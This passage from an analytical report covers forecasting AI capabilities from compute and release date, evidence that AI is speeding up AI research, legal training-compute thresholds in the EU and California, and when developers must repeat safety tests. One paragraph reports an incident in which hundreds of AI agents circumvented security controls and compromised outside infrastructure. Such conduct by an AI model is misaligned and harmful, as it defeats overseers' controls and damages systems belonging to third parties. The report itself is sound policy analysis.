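| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | It moved somewhat, mainly early on |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | No, it moved up |

"Held" means that 96 to 100 per cent of new models scored below the boundary, against a target of 98 per cent. This test is loose, because up to 4 per cent of models could lie above the boundary, twice as many as intended. A boundary that was far too high would also pass, because all the models would lie below it. The researchers therefore also measured how far the scores lay from the boundary, and that error stayed stable on the same four tasks.

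Across all six tasks, the share of new models below the boundary was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that didn't use compute. Compute was therefore useful for prediction. But a flat line is a weak baseline, and the paper doesn't compare the boundary with a trend over time, so it is unclear whether a model's compute predicts its score better than its release date does.

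The test was also fairly easy to pass. Each forecast extended only one period ahead and covered only amounts of compute already present in the earlier data. Many of the later models were new versions of old base models. Llama-3-8B alone was the base for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. For such models, the result shows that another round of post-training rarely raised the ceiling, which is weak evidence about new pre-training methods.

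The models that the researchers tested themselves provide a harder test, because they include new base models released up to March 2026, such as Qwen3. The old boundary still lay above the best scores on most tasks, and the main exceptions were in mathematics. The mathematics boundary rose mostly at high compute, as one would expect if some improvements in training help large runs more than small ones. Leaked exam questions could also raise mathematics scores, so the researchers compared results on AIME 2025 with results on an older set of problems, before and after the exam took place. They found a small shift that could easily be chance.

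Among closed frontier models, GPQA scores rose with training compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME did not. Results were also weaker on an older version of the leaderboard, where by the third period extra compute brought little or no gain on any of the six tests except MMLU. The count of four tasks out of six therefore depends on which tests the researchers chose and when.

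### Two forecasts from 2025

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the compute used for reasoning training could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had increased it tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. At that pace, it would soon make up so much of total training compute that it could grow no faster than the total, which was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to that rate by 2026.

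The timing follows from the size of the compute gap and the two growth rates. Epoch AI put DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest training runs exceeded 10^26, a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would gain three orders of magnitude a year, while the largest runs gained about 0.6, so the gap would close in about 11 months. The forecast doesn't depend much on the starting point. Epoch AI's figure for R1 is about 20 per cent of pre-training compute, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, but starting from the lower share would delay the date by less than four months.

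The outcome is only partly known. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggests that one developer had already reached this point in July 2025, sooner than the forecast implied. Developers have not published enough figures since then to show how fast reasoning training grew in 2026. Some slowdown was inevitable because reasoning training can't grow faster than total training compute for long, so only the date was uncertain. Epoch AI also thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards, but broad measures of capability show no clear sign of that so far.

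The other forecast, from September 2025, was that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI reasoned that post-training had limited room left to grow at low cost and that OpenAI was about to receive many chips. It warned that a shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could still keep the training run small.

This forecast very probably came true. OpenAI called the run behind GPT-6 Astra its largest so far, and if it meant largest in compute, that run must have exceeded GPT-4.5's. *GPT6正式发布* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 财经网 (Caijing), reports more than 100,000 chips, but that number alone would not confirm the forecast, because total compute also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run. At 10^15 operations per second and 30 per cent utilization, 100,000 chips perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days and 2.3 × 10^26 in 90, and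 newer chips perform more.

Both forecasts concern inputs, so even a perfect record would not show that anyone can predict what the models will be able to do. Models kept improving in the two and a half years after GPT-4, although by Epoch AI's figures most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. In the same figures, the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the period. A forecaster who assumed that the best models would come from the largest runs would have overestimated the training compute of most of them about 19-fold or more.

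### Trends over time in broad measures

Since training compute was such a poor guide to the best models in those years, some forecasters extend a trend in capability by date and ignore the inputs. They need a measure that doesn't run into a ceiling of 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics:

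P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Hard questions can separate models that answer all the easy ones, so the index keeps rising after models reach the top score on individual benchmarks.

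Another such measure is METR's time horizon, which is like AISI's but uses a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80. Forecasters usually plot its logarithm, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well trends by release date predict the performance of later models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, predicted the results of everything released afterwards, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their errors over the following six months. For the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

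Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The best-performing curve also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024 and nobody could have fitted a trend to such models until several existed. A forecaster who extended the ECI's straight line in mid-2024 would have predicted too little progress, and the errors would have grown with each release.

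More recent ECI scores suggest that the faster pace has continued. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, thirteen months after GPT-5. That is a rise of about 15 points a year. Three models are too few to distinguish these rates, but they show neither a sharp slowdown nor a further doubling. The overall score also hides differences between fields. Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering.

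None of the published tests described here directly compares forecasting by compute with forecasting by date. Epoch AI's curves use dates but not compute, and the boundary in *Prescriptive Scaling* does the reverse. A proper comparison would fit three curves to the same older models, one by compute, one by date and one by both, and then check which best predicted newer models.

### What a smooth trend can hide

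A steady trend might mean that gains in training efficiency and inference are predictable when added together, even if each varies more on its own. This is plausible because developers spend money where it brings the largest improvement, so when one input becomes less productive they turn to another. With GPT-5, for example, OpenAI put more effort into post-training while pre-training shrank.

But several inputs growing at the same time would produce the same line. Suppose progress is equivalent to 1.7 orders of magnitude of training compute a year. Actual training compute might supply 0.7 of this, better methods 0.5 and larger token budgets 0.5. Or training compute might still supply 0.7, but methods 0.9 and token budgets 0.1. Past scores by date would be identical in both cases. If token budgets then stopped growing, progress would fall to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year in the first case,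 but only to 1.6 in the second.

Epoch AI notes that developers increased inference compute, reinforcement learning and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months, so we can't use dates to separate their effects on the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Perhaps the acceleration depended on using more inference, or on training for the kinds of task in the other measures. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the test might have missed a change.

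According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons had historically grown more slowly than effective compute, but recently the two grew at similar rates. The author leans towards thinking that this match is a coincidence caused by growth in inference temporarily speeding up the horizons, and that the two measures are not closely tied.

Some of the smoothness comes from how people draw the graphs. A series that includes only record-breaking models can never fall, and averaging many benchmarks cancels out jumps on individual ones. The trends therefore support forecasts of a broad index over several months, as long as developers keep increasing the same inputs. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when one of those inputs stops growing.

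### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A change in the pace of research would also break a trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

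The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines public benchmarks with many internal ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thinks either Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

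METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but is very unsure of this share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it considered other factors more important in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens.

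Critics mostly accept that Anthropic sped up but dispute the reason. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. If so, the two companies' separate speedups don't amount to a second speedup at the field's frontier. The ECI scores of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation, but they can't rule out that AI's help kept the frontier moving at its faster pace.

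Another objection concerns the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments, as distinct from the final training run. Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 per cent faster, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. AI makes researchers more productive, which gives Anthropic a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. When Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The two estimates differ partly in whether they count compute that Anthropic bought because of AI as part of AI's contribution.

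The shape of the change is uncertain too. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the data quite well.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

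In an interview published the next month, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The remark is hard to reconcile with the report, but both could be true. AI could contribute a great deal while the overall rate stays the same, for example if new ideas are becoming harder to find. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the October report is better evidence about the rate.

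### Why a constant correction would fail

The forecasting formula in the first section adds g × t for better methods, keeping the yearly gain g at its past value. But if AI speeds up research, g depends on how capable the models already are. Even one change in the pace of progress affects g more than one might expect.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose also that an index like the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the index starts rising 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must be growing by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 172, a year. If training compute is still growing fivefold, everything else combined must contribute a factor of about 34. The table applies METR's range of estimates to the earlier example of a benchmark on which today's best model scores 5 per cent.

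| Rate of progress compared with before | Yearly gain needed from everything except training compute | Predicted score after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3× | 25% |
| 1.1× | 3.9× | 29% |
| 1.4× | 8.9× | 42% |
| 1.9× | 34× | 64% |
| 2.9× | 515× | 92% |

These gains reflect larger token budgets and anything else that raises scores, not only training efficiency. A 515-fold yearly gain is hard to believe, so either the highest estimate or the assumption that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute may be wrong. The range also describes only one company, so forecasters shouldn't apply it to the whole field.

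With feedback, the pace of efficiency improvement would keep changing. Suppose efficiency starts by improving 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, training compute adds 0.7, and each tenfold rise in effective compute raises the rate of efficiency improvement by half of its original value. Updating that rate once a year gives an efficiency gain of 0.5 orders of magnitude in the first year, 0.8 in the second and almost 1.2 in the third. A forecast that assumed a constant 0.5 a year would be correct after one year, but it would underestimate effective compute twofold after two years and more than ninefold after three, so its early accuracy would not show that it would stay accurate.

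The size of the feedback is very uncertain, and shortages of compute for experiments could weaken it. People may also misjudge when it starts. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that if progress continued at its current pace, models in early 2028 might speed up research inside AI companies about twofold. METR's estimate for Anthropic came more than a year before that date, but it measures the growth of capabilities from all causes, which is not quite the same quantity. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

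Future releases could help to distinguish the explanations. If Anthropic was only late to adopt large-scale reasoning training, its scores should follow a steeper straight line from late 2025 onwards. If feedback is the cause, the line should bend upwards again, unless something else slows progress at the same time. But METR's estimates from a year of data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so detecting a further bend may take several more generations of models.

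## Setting a legal threshold on training compute

A legislator who wants safety rules to cover only the most capable models has to define those models, often before anyone has built them. Training compute is convenient for this because a developer can estimate it in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A compute threshold is therefore a first filter that is easy to apply. The developer of a model above the threshold has to examine the model and report on it, even though it may not be dangerous.

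Where to put the threshold depends on what the law requires above it. If developers only have to publish a few documents, the threshold can be low, because covering some harmless models does little harm. If the duties are expensive, or the law forbids training above the threshold, covering a harmless model wastes the developer's money or prevents the model from being trained.

### Current thresholds and what they count

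The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to argue for an exception, and the Commission can correct errors in either direction, one model at a time.

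California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The law covers developers as soon as they start training such a model, according to the National Law Review. The most demanding duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, a condition that applies to most of the requirements, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie also noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP at the time. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. That order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

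The laws differ in what compute they count. The EU counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). For the model in the earlier example, which learned partly from a larger model's outputs, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rule but might be only 1.3 × 10^25 in California, whose list doesn't mention data generation. Neither list mentions the 10^26 FLOP used to train the larger model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, by contrast, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

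The EU and California both count some inference toward their training-compute thresholds, because reinforcement learning and data generation consist largely of running a model. They don't count the compute that customers use afterwards, so a model's legal status is the same whether a user gives it 16,000 tokens or 50 million.

### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals would lower the American threshold to the EU's figure. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In California, AB 1, introduced on December 7, would lower SB 53's threshold to the same level. It would also place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

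Other federal proposals concern the research that leads to new models, or states' power to regulate it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it as written, parts of California's new bills might never take effect.

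### More models pass a fixed threshold every year

As developers spend more and chips improve, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows. Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and it projects more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10^26.

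Each model above the threshold takes up some of a regulator's time. If 200 models qualify and only 15 are near the frontier, a regulator that examines them all equally spends over 90 per cent of its effort on the other 185. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but its review is still unresolved.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has raised this problem on behalf of small companies. He wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he added that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could raise costs for smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

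A rough calculation supports the word "eventually". A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at 30 per cent utilization would take about 9.3 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $19 million. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, the same run will cost less than $6 million in three years, which many startups could afford. However, a revenue test like California's would exempt most of them, so Sacks's objection is much stronger against a compute threshold alone than against one combined with a test of company size.

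### Capable models can fall below a high threshold

The opposite error became easier to see on December 4, 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute goes into its models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took much less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, adds that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 since June.

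McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so "below 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which models he meant. He said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This suggests that several Claude models fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

The statement conflicts with at least one careful outside estimate. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls estimating that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now guesses that versions 4.5 to 4.8 took less than 10^26. A regulator relying on such estimates would have wrongly placed those models above California's threshold, so a compute threshold requires developers to disclose their training compute. An earlier hint came in early 2025,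 when Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Sacks calls the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading frontier models. That may be right for the largest runs, as Grok 4 had already taken about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. But if McCandlish is right, the threshold is less than a factor of ten below the compute used for most of that year's Claude models. Sacks's figure reflects how much compute the largest developers can use, but McCandlish's is more relevant to deciding which models to examine, because it shows that a model near the frontier can be made with much less.

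McCandlish also points to a 2026 case in which hundreds of AI agents circumvented security controls and compromised outside infrastructure. Newsweek calls it the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's part in the incident. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Lowering the threshold might not be enough to cover a similar incident, because the law also limits catastrophic risk to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

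### Could inference make training thresholds useless?

Ord argues that inference-time compute could undermine a legal threshold on training compute. He estimates that using 100 times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 9 to 100 times as much pre-training compute. With that much more inference, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold, could perform on some tasks like one trained with between 2.7 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer can make the extra inference available at any time after release without changing the compute total that the law counts.

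*The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, objects to safety tests that use a fixed token budget. A law that combines a training threshold with such tests could miss a model that falls below the threshold, and even if an authority tested the model anyway, a small token budget could make it look weak.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming harder to enforce. Proposals to monitor chips often rely on training and inference producing different patterns of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that these patterns may become more alike, and finds that nobody has yet developed a full framework for governing inference.

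Defenders of thresholds reply that extra inference brings diminishing returns, that models with more training compute outperform those with less at every token budget, and that a threshold needn't be exact if the models it flags are then examined more closely. *Beyond Training* proposes rules for inference but still describes training thresholds as a useful way to screen models before release.

These replies show that the best models will usually be above the threshold, but not that every model below it is safe. The safety of models below the threshold matters more for a law meant to prevent particular harms, because a few expensive attempts may be enough to cause them. Legislators can allow for inference by lowering the threshold. If an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training at ordinary token budgets, and users can run a hundred times as much inference, Ord's figures imply a threshold between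 10^24 and about 10^25. Lowering it that far is workable if the law requires only documents and tests, but very burdensome if the law bans training above the threshold.

### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a law requires developers to examine any model trained with more than 10^26. The law covers that first model. If the catch-up rate is tenfold a year, another developer can reach the same ability with 10^26 FLOP after 5.7 months and with 3 × 10^25 after a year. The law doesn't require anyone to examine a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though it can have the same dangerous ability.

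If r is the catch-up rate, the number of months until the ability can fall below the threshold is

12 × log₁₀(compute first needed / threshold) / log₁₀ r

| Catch-up rate per year | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12 months | 37 months | 62 months |
| 10× | 5.7 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 16× | 4.8 months | 15 months | 25 months |
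| 60× | 3.2 months | 10 months | 17 months |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 extends its useful life by a year if training efficiency improves tenfold a year, but by less than seven months if it improves 60-fold. Extra inference shortens these periods. If ten times as much inference can replace a factor of three in training compute, a developer willing to pay for that inference can match a model at the 10^26 threshold with a third of the training compute, even before efficiency improves.

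Legislators act more slowly than training efficiency improves. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions once a year, but it can only recommend changes. If efficiency improves more than threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover all models with the ability in this example by the first annual review.

The threshold would still have been useful, because the first model with the ability was above it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that large developers will tend to discover new abilities first. A government that learns of a dangerous ability from the first developer can use the following months to prepare for its spread, for example by having software flaws fixed. On this view, the table shows how much warning a threshold gives. But the warning depends on testing the first model adequately,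 and in the least favourable case it lasts about three months.

### Lowering or indexing the threshold

A threshold would have to fall at the catch-up rate to keep covering models of the same ability. If that rate is tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^24 in two years, and the number of models above it would grow even faster than it does now. If the aim is instead to cover a similar number of models each year, the threshold would have to rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would include about 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028.

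The two kinds of index diverge quickly. A threshold set at one-tenth of Grok 4's training compute would start at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, that threshold would rise with them to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after a year, when the ability in the example would take only 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An index tied to the frontier suits a law meant to reveal what the newest models can do, but it's a poor basis for controlling an ability that already exists.

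The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes much lower figures in its 2025 draft treaty. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and would monitor runs of 10^22 or more. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training, which would otherwise let developers reach the forbidden abilities while staying within the limits.

McCandlish's statement is a problem for treaties that restrict research less. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposed international slowdown under which countries would share algorithmic advances openly and monitor all large computing clusters. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan assumes. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took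 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, that figure would be 10^25 FLOP a year later.

### Measuring the model instead

A threshold based on pre-training loss would reflect better methods and data, which a compute total leaves out. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, since it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

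Kaplan's own data show that that omission can be large. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create other safety problems. And because companies measure loss on different text, legislators could not set one figure for all of them.

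Capability tests, which measure what a finished model can do, come closest to what the law is meant to address. They reflect every gain in training efficiency and, with a large enough token budget, the effect of inference-time compute. But testing is expensive, and the results depend on the budget and tools the tester chooses. The developer may also have used the model internally for weeks before an outside evaluator has results. Testing every new model would be impractical, so an authority would still need a rule that is easy to apply for choosing which ones to test. Capability tests are therefore better used to correct a compute threshold than to replace it. Regulators could use them to exempt harmless models above the threshold and cover dangerous ones below it, much as the EU's rules on rebuttal and designation allow.

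### Regulating the developer instead

A threshold on company size removes much of the uncertainty about individual models, because the law can then apply to all of a covered developer's strong models, including those trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. California's revenue test instead narrows a list of models that the compute threshold has already selected. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of size, since a well-funded laboratory with no product yet could train a very capable model while having almost no revenue.

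Research spending is closer to what matters than training compute is. SB 27, the other California bill of December 2026, would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, including pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold matters less in this bill, because a developer that spends that much will very probably have passed it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that from April 2027 the bill would cap the share of compute that such a company can use for frontier research. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

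A cap on research compute also covers experiments, data generation and models that a company never releases. In 2024, less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to final training runs, so a rule about single runs misses most of the activity that produces better methods. Such a rule also gives developers a reason to keep each run just below the threshold. *Beyond Training* cites work that identifies several techniques for reaching frontier abilities while staying below a threshold, including heavy use of inference. A company gains less from these techniques if the law counts all its research compute.

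The difficulty is accounting for how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job with its purpose and the chip-hours it used. In one of the paper's examples, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 per cent with one. Someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, and a company under a strict limit would have good reason to mislabel them. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough for this, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

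A spending test also does little about developers who copy an ability cheaply, though it can cover those who reach it first. At their 2025 levels of spending, the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax would probably be far below SB 27's $1 billion threshold, even if they operated in California. Yet Z.ai later matched an OpenAI model only six months after that model's release.

### Duties at the point of use

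The remaining option is to regulate inference directly. California's SB 53 comes close to this for models used inside companies. It requires large developers to submit confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The law still uses training compute to determine which models this requirement covers.

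SB 27 would go further by imposing a waiting period. For some time after the last change to a frontier model's weights, a very large developer could not use the model to automate its own frontier research, though it could still train it, evaluate it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security. This would restrict a particular use of inference, and *Beyond Training* had found no restriction of that kind in the existing threshold laws.

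A threshold on inference compute would be much harder to design than one on training compute. A cyberattack that took 50 million tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 10^19 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is a millionth of the EU's training threshold. The same model would use as much compute to write 5,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, which a single business customer might need in a day. A limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop much ordinary work, so rules for inference would have to depend on what the model is doing.

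The company that runs the model can best check this because it can see and refuse requests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have extended duties to companies that provide computing power. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, where its developer can't see the requests. Rules about use do little to control such models, so a developer's duties can't have much effect after it decides to release the weights.

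## Deciding when a developer must repeat its safety tests

A safety test covers one version of a model, used in one way. Its result becomes less informative as the developer trains the model further or gives it better tools, so someone has to decide when to test again. The first company policies based that decision on effective compute.

### Multiples and margins

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a model approached the danger level before the necessary safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 rule to test at every twofold increase during training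 runs. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Testing at intervals is safe only if the tests give a warning well before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the tests start to give a warning at 10^26. A model just below 10^26 passes. Staff test it again after a fourfold increase, at just under 4 × 10^26. That is still below the danger level, and the remaining factor of 1.5 lets training continue while they run the tests. If they tested only after every eightfold increase, the model could reach almost 8 × 10^26 before the next test.

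Repeating tests at a set multiple of effective compute, rather than on fixed dates, also makes them more frequent when progress speeds up. The table shows how long it takes to reach each multiple at two rates of growth in effective compute. The slower rate combines fivefold yearly growth in training compute with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and the faster rate achieves two years of that progress in one.

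| Increase that requires a new test | Time at 15-fold growth a year | Time at 225-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 4× | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 6× | 7.9 months | 4.0 months |

Testing every six months would allow a 3.9-fold increase between tests at the slower rate, which is within a sixfold margin, but a 15-fold increase at the faster rate, which far exceeds it.

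### How a model can stay below the trigger

A developer can only estimate effective compute, because it knows how much compute it used but not exactly how much its methods have improved. Suppose training compute doubles and the developer thinks its new methods are 1.8 times as efficient. By its estimate, effective compute has grown 3.6-fold and no test is due. If the methods are really three times as efficient, effective compute has grown sixfold and used up the whole margin.

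Reasoning training makes the error larger. Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. It pre-trains the next one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods that are 1.5 times as efficient, and adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. On reasoning tasks, that reinforcement learning helps as much as ten times more pre-training would.

| What the developer counts | Increase since the last test |
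|---|---|
| All training compute | 2.2× |
| All training compute, adjusted for better pre-training methods | 3.3× |
| Pre-training, adjusted for better methods and for the gain from reasoning training | 30× |

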